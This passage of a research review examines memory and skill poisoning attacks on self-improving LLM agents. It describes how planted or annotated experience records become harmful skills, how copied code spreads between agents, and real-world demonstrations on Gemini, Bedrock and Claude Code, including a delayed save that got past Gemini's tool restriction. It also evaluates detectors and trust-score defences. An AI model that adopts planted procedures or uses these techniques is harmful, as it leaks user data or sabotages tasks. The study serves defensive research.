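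But Noor and Jiang also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to write SED's rules, including the ones that were too broad. The model had resisted a hidden instruction, yet it overgeneralised from an attack that had worked on another model. OEP relies on overgeneralisation, so a model that resists prompt injection may still be vulnerable to OEP.

### Records that work as a set

The ten OEP cases all push towards the same rule, but each still includes its own warning. *MemIncept*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attack in which several ordinary-looking requests lead to stored records that look harmless individually and steer the agent only in combination. The method searches for a set of records that together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome and that resemble the victim's likely requests closely enough for the agent to retrieve them.

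According to the abstract, these sets worked significantly better than single-record attacks and about as well as openly malicious ones, and both automated filters and people had difficulty spotting the sets. This is a problem for any check that reads one record at a time, because the harm comes from the records in combination.

It also makes the attack depend on how many records the agent retrieves. Suppose the argument is spread across three records. EHRAgent retrieves four per task, so it could receive all three if genuine records take up no more than one place. AgentDriver retrieves only one, so it would receive at most one of the three.

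## Experiments on turning misleading experiences into skills

When an agent distils a planted record into a skill, it writes the attacker's step into a new text with its own name and description. The agent can then follow that text without rereading the record.

The step may also become harder to recognise, because the model that writes the skill rewords what it read. Rewording can also drop conditions, as with the email rule for customer lists. The skill is stored in a separate library, so it remains after the record is deleted. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on how to repair items derived from unsafe records.

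### Warning signs before and after distillation

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) experimented with 150 experience records for an agent that works with everyday apps, such as a music player and a payment service. In 65 records, a harmful action was given a legitimate-sounding purpose. For example, data was sent to an outside address as a "backup". Another 65 described the same kinds of action in openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean. The harmful actions were leaking data, gaining excessive access, transferring money without permission and leaving a lasting backdoor.

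Two systems turned the records into skills. SkillX splits a record into several small skills, while Anything2Skill, in its document mode, writes fewer and longer ones. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the skills, chose among them and judged whether records and skills were malicious.

| System and type of record | Records that yielded skills | Skills | Records flagged by the judge | Skills flagged by the judge |
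|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX, disguised | 65 of 65 | 264 | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| SkillX, openly malicious | 65 of 65 | 241 | – | 27.0% |
| Anything2Skill, disguised | 27 of 65 | 30 | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, openly malicious | 0 of 65 | 0 | 100% | – |

The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% on SkillX is hard to interpret because the two percentages count different things. SkillX made about four skills from each record, and some of them were harmless. For example, from a record about backing up a music library, it made one skill that lists the songs and another that emails the list to a backup address. If one skill in four contained the harmful action, a perfect judge would flag only 25% of the skills. Ying and colleagues don't report how many of the 264 skills contained a harmful action, so we can't tell how many the judge missed.

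The judge flagged 27.0% of the skills made from the openly malicious records. That is 65 skills, the same as the number of records, which is what you'd expect if the judge caught one harmful skill per record. The paper doesn't say how the flagged skills were distributed, though. The disguised records went through the same process, but the judge flagged their skills less than half as often, so the legitimate wording did hide some of the harm from the judge.

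Detection rates before and after distillation are easier to compare for Anything2Skill, because it made nearly one skill per record. Detection fell from 100% before distillation to 44.4% after. In a later test of all 30 skills, the judge flagged 26.7%. But distillation also worked as a filter, because the system made no skills from the openly malicious records and skipped more than half of the disguised ones.

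Part of the loss in detection comes from the reassuring names and descriptions that each system writes for its skills. The judge flagged 36.7% of 30 disguised SkillX skills when it saw only their content, but 10.0% when it also saw their names and descriptions. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 46.7% and 26.7%. These are small samples.

### How often agents selected the skills

Ying and colleagues then gave the agents new tasks and checked which skills they selected. On SkillX, the agent selected a skill that counted as a policy violation on 56.2% of 32 tasks related to the harmful records and on 20.0% of 15 unrelated tasks. On Anything2Skill, it did so on 89.2% of 65 related tasks, and the search returned a malicious skill on 95.0% of 20 unrelated tasks.

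Ying and colleagues call these rates "routing-level surrogates, not live-compromise rates". The rates measure which skill the agent picked and how the detectors classified it. No agent carried out a harmful action on a live service. In a small extra test, the agent wrote code containing a dangerous call on three of four poisoned tasks and neither of two clean ones, but the researchers didn't run the code against real services.

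The makeup of the skill libraries also made bad selections likely. Of the 356 skills in the SkillX library, 305 came from poisoned records. The Anything2Skill library contained only the 30 skills made from disguised records, so almost any search that returned a skill would return one of those. By comparison, only 9% of the store in the MemoryGraft experiment was planted. The 89.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often these skills would be selected over ordinary ones.

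The selection rates are also hard to reconcile with the detection rates. A task counted towards the 56.2% only if the judge or a list of suspicious text patterns flagged the selected skill, but each of these detectors flagged only about 11% of the disguised skills. If the definition is taken literally, either the agent favoured skills that looked suspicious, or it selected several skills per task and one flagged skill was enough for the task to count. A harmful skill that escaped both detectors wouldn't have counted, so the real rate of harmful selections could be higher.

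### Skills that outlive their source

To test whether the violations persisted after the source records were deleted, Ying and colleagues ran 25 tasks in three conditions. The agent triggered the violation measure on 68% of tasks with the poisoned record directly in the prompt, 40% with the skill library, and 32% with the skill library after deletion. The reported 80.0% persistence is the ratio of the last two rates, or eight tasks to ten.

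Deleting the records didn't change the skill library, so the two-task difference is probably random variation in the model's choices. The skills survived because the system stores them separately from the records and has no mechanism for applying deletions to both. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a survival rate, but survival follows from this design and should occur in any system that stores skills the same way.

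The record was more effective than the skill, partly because the test put the record directly in the prompt, while the skill had to be selected before it could appear there.

### How many records it takes

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker can influence a skill made from many people's records. In the paper's attack, PoisonedEvolution, the attacker is an ordinary contributor who can read the existing skill and add records to a shared pool, but can't see other people's records or edit the skill.

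The attack works only if the attacker's records get into the batch from which the model writes the skill, the model treats the bad step as worth repeating, and the step remains in the final text. Chen and colleagues counted a trial as a success when the new skill contained the intended behaviour. With three of the attacker's records in a batch of 30, the attack succeeded in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) on SkillClaw, a system that learns from many users' sessions. On Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before merging the lessons, it succeeded in 369 of 600 (61.5%).

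Planting more than one matching record greatly increased the success rate. In a batch of 30 records, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one planted record, 21 with two and all 25 with three. With three planted records among 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25. A model that looks for common practice can dismiss one odd record as an accident, but two or three matching records look like a habit.

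OEP, by contrast, had only a slight effect when planted cases were a small share of the batch. This may be because the agents in that study wrote a single general rule, so the attacker's lesson had to displace the others. A skill can contain many instructions, so it can include the attacker's step without leaving out any others.

The kind of harm also affected the result. Advice to disable safety checks got into the skill in 146 of 150 trials on SkillClaw but in only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues gave Trace2Skill records of failed tasks, which it used to infer what the agent should have done. Disabling a check seldom looks like the missing step that would have made the task succeed.

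These results may overstate the risk from seriously harmful steps. Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful targets with harmless stand-ins, such as temporary folders and local test addresses, and a model might accept those but reject the real targets. They also switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw. They measured only the text of the skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would follow it.

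### Skills made from true successes

SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution put a harmful action into the record, but *SkillPoison* describes an attack that uses clean experiences. The attacker picks a habit that is right for some tasks, selects verified successes in which the agent used it, and adds notes that attribute the successes to the habit. Because the records come from several kinds of task, the habit looks generally useful, and the model that writes the skill leaves out the conditions under which the habit was right.

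One example involves pandas, a software library for working with tables. Renumbering the rows after selecting some of them is right if the task calls for new row numbers. After seeing several such tasks, the agent wrote a skill for renumbering the rows after any filtering, grouping or selection. It then failed a problem that it had solved without the attack, because the correct answer kept the original row numbers. A filter checking the original records would have found no failed tasks or dangerous actions.

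The SkillPoison team tested the attack with 15 records on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, which builds skills from an agent's dialogues. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three benchmarks: HANS (judging whether one sentence follows from another), PAWS (judging whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning), and DS1000 (writing working pandas code). The team also adapted SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution to these tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

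| Pipeline and task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after SkillPoison | Behaviour rate, SkillPoison | Behaviour rate, adapted SkillJack | Behaviour rate, adapted PoisonedEvolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, HANS | 94.00 | 24.00 | 73.68 | 56.84 | 42.11 |
| AutoSkill, PAWS | 80.00 | 57.62 | 17.86 | 12.37 | 13.44 |
| AutoSkill, DS1000 | 53.57 | 44.05 | 30.56 | 14.29 | 7.10 |
| Trace2Skill, HANS | 92.00 | 13.00 | 71.05 | 67.37 | 50.53 |
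| Trace2Skill, PAWS | 78.57 | 3.81 | 95.71 | 84.41 | 93.55 |
| Trace2Skill, DS1000 | 53.57 | 35.95 | 36.64 | 14.29 | 10.71 |

The behaviour rate here is the share of questions, among those the agent answered correctly without the attack, that it got wrong under the attack in the way the attacker intended. On PAWS, for example, for an answer to count, the agent had to say that two sentences meant the same, report that the skill had influenced it, and base its answer on the words the sentences shared.

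### The 95.71% headline

The abstract of *SkillPoison* gives a success rate of 95.71% for experiments on three benchmarks, but that figure is the highest in the study and comes from one model on the PAWS benchmark with the Trace2Skill pipeline. On the same benchmark and pipeline, the rate was 24.12% with Qwen V3.8 Flash and 17.24% with GPT-5.5.

Changing the pipeline made a similar difference. On PAWS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a rate of 17.86% with AutoSkill, which adds a skill to the prompt only if its search finds the skill relevant. The team set up Trace2Skill to load the skill for every question, so the 95.71% rate doesn't reflect the retrieval step that a planted memory normally has to pass.

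The choice of questions also helped the attack. The team excluded question types unrelated to the target habit, and the habit gives the wrong answer on every HANS question they used. An agent doing a normal mix of work would meet fewer such questions.

The numbers for PAWS are also slightly inconsistent. The accuracy figures imply that the agent answered 165 of 210 questions correctly without the attack and 8 after it. That drop supports a rate of around 95%, but no whole number out of 165 gives 95.71%. The rates for the two adapted attacks on PAWS fit a total of 186 questions. The team may have scored different attacks against different runs without an attack, so SkillPoison's two-point lead over PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill means little.

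### An attacker who can choose and annotate the records

In SkillPoison, the attacker can choose which successful records the agent learns from and attach notes to them, but can't change the agent's actions, the result of a task or the finished skill. This is a strong assumption. It could fit someone who prepares a training set or has broken into the system that collects records. An ordinary user can submit tasks but usually can't choose which finished tasks become skills.

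The attacker also seems to supply all 15 records, so the model has no ordinary ones from which to learn when the habit is wrong. Pan and colleagues' test of skewed selections suggests that this helps the attacker a lot. SkillPoison was weaker with fewer records. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, the behaviour rate was 23.50% with five records and 73.50% with ten. With AutoSkill, the rate was 1.32% with five records.

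The team removed the notes to test how much the attack depends on them. On HANS with AutoSkill, this raised accuracy from 24% to 96%, slightly above the score without an attack. Accuracy also reached 96% when the team kept the notes but stopped organising the records across different kinds of task. On DS1000, removing either part changed accuracy by less than four points, but the full attack had lowered it by only about ten points.

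One type of note describes how the result would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Without this note, the behaviour rate on HANS fell from 73.68% to 1.03% with AutoSkill, and from 71.05% to 34.02% with Trace2Skill. In OEP, the planted cases also did much less harm without their warnings. In both studies, explaining why a case mattered had more influence than the case itself. An attacker who could select true successes but not comment on them would apparently have achieved very little on HANS.

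TBA is an attack that needs only queries to the agent, so it doesn't assume access to the records. But according to Noor and Jiang, it teaches the agent a skill whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger, so it doesn't show that an ordinary user could use queries alone to plant a harmful skill that needs no trigger.

### Why two earlier attacks failed in SkillPoison's first trial

Before its main experiment, SkillPoison tested SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, with nine cases for each combination. SkillJack produced the complete target behaviour in three of nine cases on Trace2Skill and in none on AutoSkill. PoisonedEvolution never produced it, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of its cases. Of the 36 cases, the systems rejected 24, kept part of the behaviour in nine and kept all of it in three.

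This is hard to reconcile with the 369 successes in 600 trials that Chen and colleagues reported for PoisonedEvolution, also on Trace2Skill. At that 61.5% success rate, nine trials in a row would all fail by chance about once in 5,000 times, so the two tests must have differed in some important way.

Different definitions of success explain some of the gap for SkillJack. Ying and colleagues counted a record as extracted if it yielded any skill, while the *SkillPoison* trial required the complete target behaviour. The nine partial results might have counted under the looser definition, but even then only 12 of the 36 cases would have succeeded.

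The trial also used neither of the systems in Ying and colleagues' study, SkillX and Anything2Skill. SkillX makes skills from nearly everything it receives. In its conversation mode, Anything2Skill learns only from the user's messages and discards the assistant's. The harmful actions were in the assistant's messages, so the system made skills from only 7 of the 65 disguised records. AutoSkill also learns from dialogues, and a similar rule could explain why SkillJack failed on it, but *SkillPoison* doesn't report one.

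The kind of record may have affected PoisonedEvolution's result on Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues used failed tasks, where the attacker's step appeared to be the missing repair, while SkillPoison's method relies on verified successes. It isn't clear which kind the trial used, or whether it kept the harmless stand-ins.

The strongest clue is in SkillPoison's main experiment, where adapted versions of the same two attacks did well on Trace2Skill, with SkillJack reaching 84.41% on PAWS and PoisonedEvolution 93.55%. The team made all the attacks in this comparison teach the same mild habit, such as judging two sentences by the words they share. The first trial presumably used more openly harmful actions, since the team attributes many rejections to visible conflicts between the planted behaviour and the task.

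If so, the systems' response depended more on what the attacker wanted the agent to do than on how the attacker presented it. This would also fit the results for Anything2Skill, which rejected openly malicious records, and Trace2Skill, which tended not to adopt advice about disabling checks. SkillPoison's high rates would then be stronger evidence that attackers can teach an agent a bad habit than that they can teach it to leak data or move money.

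### Planted skills that agents copy into new ones

A harmful procedure can also spread from one skill to another without any record of a past task. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that read existing skills, which here are pieces of code, before writing their own. The attacker publishes harmful skills in a shared library. Even if the agent never runs them, it may copy the harmful code into a new skill that it writes, stores and runs itself.

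The researchers put eight planted skills in a library with 232 ordinary ones and gave six models 153 software tasks. Depending on the model, the agents copied the planted pattern into a new skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. For every model, at least one planted skill was among the five retrieved on 78.4% of tasks, so the differences between models come from how often they copied the pattern after retrieving it. GPT-OSS-120B copied it on 25.9% of those tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 53.3%. Multiplying DeepSeek's 53.3% by the 78.4% retrieval rate gives its overall rate of 41.8%.

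The planted skills included cues that encouraged copying. Without them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks. Ordinary imitation can therefore spread harmful code, though Wu and colleagues report this result for only one model.

EVOMAL gives firmer evidence of harm than the studies of skill text or selection, because nearly all the copied code ran and contacted a test server inside an isolated environment. But the setup favoured copying, because the agent had to write a reusable tool for each task and could read the retrieved skills but not call them. An agent that could call existing skills would probably copy them less often, though it might run the planted skill directly.

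On 15 software-testing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 66.7% under a targeted attack and almost as high, 60.0%, in a control that, according to the table's caption, contained neither the cues nor the harmful code. Either the measure sometimes counts ordinary imitation, or the control contained some of that material after all. In the main test, the rates were 18.3 to 32.0 percentage points above the control, and those differences are a better guide to the attack's effect.

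Copying removed some warning signs, as distillation did in SkillJack. A safety classifier flagged two of the eight planted skills but only 2% of the agents' infected copies. It flagged infected copies less often than the clean skills that the agents wrote, 7% of which it flagged.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether removing the planted skills would stop the copying. They removed the attacker's skills after the initial round, then ran five more rounds, each time replacing half the library with skills the agents had just written. The copying rate rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and rose slightly to 29.4% with Gemma 4. It stayed about level with Devstral and declined with the other three models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the most at first, but its rate fell back to the baseline immediately because its new skills were so specific that later searches didn't retrieve them.

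They describe the spread with a reproduction number, as in models of epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ.

Here, c is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill it has retrieved, q is the average number of times the search retrieves that skill per round, and φ is the share of new skills that survive when the library is replaced. If c is 0.5, q is 3 and φ is 0.5, then ρ is 0.75 and the infection should die out. If q is 5 instead, ρ is 1.25 and the infection should spread.

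The formula explains why a broadly useful skill can be more dangerous than one that agents copy readily but seldom find. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, it predicted that the infection would sustain itself, but the infection collapsed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to similar copies crowding each other out of the search results, which lowers q as the number of copies grows.

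## Reports from deployed agents

Reports about products in everyday use are much rarer than experiments, and they mostly describe planted facts and instructions. Dash and colleagues cite three such reports as "real-world incidents" involving Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, but only the Microsoft report describes attempts against real users. It is about assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, not Azure. In the Gemini and Bedrock reports, researchers attacked their own account or software.

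The table adds a later demonstration on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Product | What the attacker planted | Demonstration or real use | Reported change by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | False facts about the user | Demonstration | None for this attack |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | An instruction to send data to an outside server | Demonstration | None, since Amazon considers existing safeguards enough |
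| Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and others | Claims that a company is a trusted source | Real attempts by 31 companies | New protections in Copilot |
| Claude Code | Instructions in memory and settings | Demonstration | Memories removed from the system prompt |

None of these reports shows a planted success record or a skill an agent wrote for itself changing a deployed agent's work.

### False facts in Gemini

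In late 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the new memory feature in Gemini Advanced. He gave Gemini a document about Albert Einstein that contained a hidden instruction, and asked for a summary. Gemini saved several false statements about Rehberger, including that he was 102 years old. He then asked Gemini his age to confirm that the false memory affected its answers. He published the result in February 2025 on his blog, Embrace The Red, as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

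Gemini generally avoids using sensitive tools while it processes untrusted text, and these seem to include the tool that saves memories. Rehberger got around the restriction by making the save wait for the user's next reply, so Gemini treated the save as the user's own request. The conditional commands in MPBench work the same way.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. These ratings have some basis, because the user has to open the attacker's document and keep talking to Gemini, which shows a notice whenever it saves a memory. Rehberger objected that the harm to an individual user could still be significant.

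Rehberger had reported the underlying technique to Google more than a year before. According to Techzine, Google had stopped earlier data leaks by restricting how Gemini displays links, but took no further steps against the technique. Rehberger promised to update his post if Google fixed the memory attack, and the post listed no fix as of February 2026.

### An extra step in a travel agent

The Bedrock demonstration is closer to a planted procedure. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in *When AI Remembers Too Much* in October 2025. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, and turned on the memory feature.

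In the scenario, the victim asked the assistant to read a web page that contained a hidden instruction. The assistant answered normally. When the session ended, a model summarised the conversation for long-term memory and included the hidden instruction under an invented heading. Bedrock then added the summary to the system instructions of every later session. When the victim returned days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also sent the details to an outside server, but the victim saw only an ordinary confirmation.

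The stored text therefore changed how the agent carried out a task, but it was a direct instruction and was not presented as a record of a past success. It also didn't have to resemble the new request, because the agent loads its whole memory every time.

Unit 42's researchers used Amazon's default prompts and left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter protects effectively when developers turn on its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that this would mitigate the attack, and doesn't consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. But it reports no run with the filter on and no success rate with the filter off, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work.

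The damage such an attack could do depends partly on how long memories are kept and whether users share them. Developers can keep Bedrock memories for up to 365 days, so one bad summary could last a year. Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so a poisoned page affected only the person who had asked the agent to read it. In MINJA and OEP, users share a memory, so one attacker can affect all of them.

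### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison the memories of potential customers' AI assistants. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let websites add the buttons easily.

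These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the claim, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its report opens with a hypothetical story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking such a button. The researchers note that the prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that this changed over time. The sample could be missing many cases, because a button on a website wouldn't show up in email traffic unless someone emailed the link.

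The planted text is a claim about a company that also works as an instruction to favour it, much like the brand preferences in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't teach the assistant how to do a task.

MPBench's write rates are only limited evidence about this attack, because Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can send messages as the user. In this attack, the prompt arrives in the user's own input field. Nothing obvious marks it as suspicious, since people do ask assistants to remember things.

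Microsoft lists several protections in Copilot, including filters for known attack patterns and a separation between the user's instructions and outside content. The separation probably wouldn't help much by itself, because the assistant receives the company's prompt as the user's words. Microsoft also says that in "multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, but it doesn't give a number. It doesn't report what the makers of the other assistants changed.

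### A poisoned package and Claude Code

The Claude Code demonstration, MemoryTrap, comes from the technology company Cisco. OWASP, a community organisation that publishes security guidance, describes it in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post whose author took part in the Cisco research.

A developer copies a code repository and asks Claude Code for help. The agent notices missing software packages and suggests installing them, and the developer approves. The malicious content then reaches Claude Code's memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in the agent's work. From there it can influence later sessions in unrelated projects, even after the computer restarts.

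This resembles the route in the MemoryGraft experiment. The package's own code probably writes to the memory, in which case the attacker doesn't have to get the model to save anything. The objection to that experiment, that such an attacker could do harm more directly, applies here too.

After Cisco disclosed the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. The model should now give a planted memory less authority, but the OWASP post doesn't claim that the change stops a package from writing one.

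### Downloaded skills and self-written skills

Users can also install malicious skills written by an attacker, for example from a marketplace such as ClawHub. When an agent writes a skill itself, the attacker supplies only a misleading experience for it to learn from. A report of a malicious download therefore isn't evidence that deployed agents have learned bad procedures from their own work.

OWASP's list of risks for agents makes a similar distinction. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, classes poisoned components that an agent loads while running as supply-chain vulnerabilities and gives memory poisoning its own entry. It doesn't mention self-written skills, which would presumably belong under memory poisoning.

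Whether an agent downloaded a malicious skill or wrote it itself matters to anyone investigating an attack. Everyone who downloads a malicious skill gets the same file, so a marketplace can scan it, remove it and warn users by name. A self-written skill may exist on only one machine, and two agents that learn from the same planted record would probably word their skills differently.

Dash and colleagues add that nothing inspects a skill before Hermes saves it, and that Hermes may reinforce a bad skill over time. Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions build on the attacker's step, and other steps may come to depend on it. This reinforcement is plausible, but MPBench doesn't measure it because the benchmark checks only one follow-up session.

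The two routes can merge, as they did when the coding agents in EVOMAL copied code from a shared library into their own skills. Hermes keeps both kinds of skill in one folder, so a user who finds a harmful step may not be able to tell how it got there.

### Why a planted success could go unreported

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has done this. Microsoft could find the promotional prompts because each contained an explicit request to remember something, and it advises security teams to search links for such words. A planted success doesn't need such a request, and if the attack is trigger-free, later requests contain no odd phrase to search for either.

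The results of a planted record also look like ordinary work. If an agent cleans a supplier list and leaves out the row count, the user may never notice, or will probably blame the model. Even someone who finds the faulty record may be unable to tell whether an attacker planted it, because agents also store their own mistakes as successes, such as the unjustified refunds in Shao and colleagues' study.

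In the developer guide *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida notes that a poisoned message can sit in a database for weeks before it has any effect, making the effect hard to trace to its source. Public collections of incidents are also incomplete. OWASP described its collection for January to April 2026 as not designed to be exhaustive.

The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against such attacks if they are unlikely to become public. If there had been ten independent attacks, each with a 5% chance of being discovered and published, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, that figure would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance of publication, but it is probably low for an attack that leaves so few signs.

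It's also possible that few attackers have tried. The assistants in the Gemini and Microsoft reports mainly remember facts and preferences, so they have little procedural memory to attack. Agents that write their own skills are still fairly new to ordinary users. An attacker who wants to promote a product can also put a request behind a button, which is much easier than faking a past success.

### OWASP's entry on memory poisoning

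OWASP (2025) published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. More than 100 industry experts contributed to the list, which is meant to identify the most critical risks. "Memory & Context Poisoning" is entry ASI06.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the entry as the poisoning of retrieval databases, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's logic or set off risky behaviour across sessions or agents. This description covers both PoisonedRAG's wrong answers and MemoryGraft's false successes. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* also includes the spread of bad memories between cooperating agents and slow drift, in which many small changes shift what an agent has stored.

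ASI06 shows that security experts take the risk seriously, but not how often it occurs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the attacks behind the list "are not theoretical risks", but they give no number of incidents or victims, and their example for ASI06, the "Gemini Memory Attack", is presumably Rehberger's demonstration on his own account. Microsoft notes that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also lists memory poisoning. That listing doesn't measure frequency either.

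One of the nine guidelines in ASI06, as Velida quotes it, is that developers should prevent an agent's own output from going back automatically into trusted memory, because errors could then reinforce themselves. Taken literally, this would forbid the rule M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}, by which an agent that learns from experience stores each success for reuse. The guideline is hard to follow fully even in a simple chatbot. Velida's agent, which answers questions about health data, doesn't store raw tool results, but it sends its earlier answers back to the model when a user reopens an old conversation.

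## Tests of defences that inspect what a memory says

An agent that stores its own successes needs a way to tell sound records from planted ones. The most direct way is to read each record before storing or using it, and reject any that look harmful. Prompt-injection detectors already read web pages and emails this way, so Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench.

### Four prompt-injection detectors

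The detectors range from PIGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, to PromptArmor, which uses a general language model with 70 billion parameters. In the table, the attacks with explicit signs are the two kinds of command and repetition, and the attacks without them are planted facts, false precedents and planted skills. A false alarm is a harmless text that the detector flags. All figures are percentages.

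| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught, explicit signs | Caught, no explicit signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
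| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

PromptArmor did best, but it caught half as many attacks that lacked explicit signs as attacks that had them. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks.

When planted records are rare, most of the records PromptArmor flags would be genuine, even with a false alarm rate of only 1%. If 10 records in 10,000 were planted and had no explicit signs, it would flag about four of them, along with 100 genuine ones.

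Most of the percentages fit a sample of 300 attacks, 120 of them without explicit signs, so the 42.50% is probably 51 of those 120. The 120 include both planted facts and planted procedures, and Dash and colleagues give no separate figure for false precedents.

Retraining on memory poisoning improved some detectors, although the paper concludes that it brought no meaningful improvement. CommandSans caught more attacks with far fewer false alarms, and PIGuard's detection rate on attacks without explicit signs rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, about level with a model 800 times its size. PromptArmor got slightly worse. So a detector can learn something about these attacks, but it may have learned the style of the benchmark, because one model wrote the test cases from a set of templates. Even after retraining, no detector caught half of the attacks without explicit signs.

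### Why a false precedent contains no command

An explicit command to save something in an agent's memory has recognisable wording, such as a verb like "save", a mention of memory, or a phrase that makes an order apply in future. A false precedent doesn't need such wording, because the agent saves logs of finished work without being told to, and the attacker's step is just one line in such a log.

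The step may also be normal in other circumstances. Fetching a settings file from a server is routine if the company owns the server but dangerous if the attacker does, and the log can look the same in both cases. A detector would have to know which servers the agent is allowed to contact. Dash and colleagues recommend checking a candidate memory against what the agent has permission to store and do, but they didn't test such a check.

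*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for planted procedures alone. It tested agents on three sets of tasks, using either direct corruption of stored experiences or an adapted version of MemoryGraft. PIGuard cut the success of the direct attack by 57% to 63%, but cut the success of the MemoryGraft attack by only 16% to 25%.

Using a stronger model to inspect the records didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues called a record risky if the agent did worse with it than with a neutral version of the same record. When the detectors were allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the safe records, Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, found 41% to 49% of the risky ones. A small classifier trained on the text of such records found 41% to 61%.

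### Trust scores that fade with age

A detector's verdict is usually yes or no. A trust score is a number that the agent can store with the record and use again each time it searches. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested one on a health-records agent. Their defence works in this order:

1. A guard, which is a second instance of the agent's own model, screens the request and then the agent's code and answer.
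2. The candidate record gets a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the guard's assessment, whether the answer is right, and whether the text contains dangerous code or a known pattern of poisoning. The system can also rerun the code in isolation.
3. The agent stores the record only if the score is high enough and no critical check failed.
4. At each later search, the system lowers the score according to the record's age, drops records below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust together.

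The fourth step lowers trust in records as they age, which is meant to let a poisoned memory recover over time. If trust halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5, a record that starts at 0.9 drops out after about 25 days. An honest record with the same starting score drops out after the same time, so decay limits how long a planted record can do harm but doesn't help to identify it.

Sunil and colleagues ran 101 MINJA-style attacks, which try to make the agent look up one patient's data under another patient's number. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring step. The highest score was 0.4, and the system rejected all of them, including the honest ones. This kept poisoned records out but left the agent with no memory to learn from.

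With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 151 candidates and stored 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned, so about two thirds of the new memory came from the attacker. In a simulated search with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of the poisoned entries.

Decay therefore could not help in either run, because the first had nothing to decay and in the second every record had just received full marks. The underlying weakness is that the same model served as both agent and guard, so an attacker's explanation that persuades it as agent will probably persuade it as guard too. The system failed even though it could compare answers with known correct ones.

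In the same study, honest records already in memory reduced the attack's success rate without any trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it held six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient.

The poisoned records contained worked code, but the harmful part was a false statement about where a patient's data was stored. This is therefore closer to a test of planted facts than to a test of planted procedures.

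### Ranking risky records lower

Srivastava and He suggest a simpler use of a score, which they did not test. They would subtract a penalty for risk from a record's similarity to the request:

score = similarity − λ × risk,

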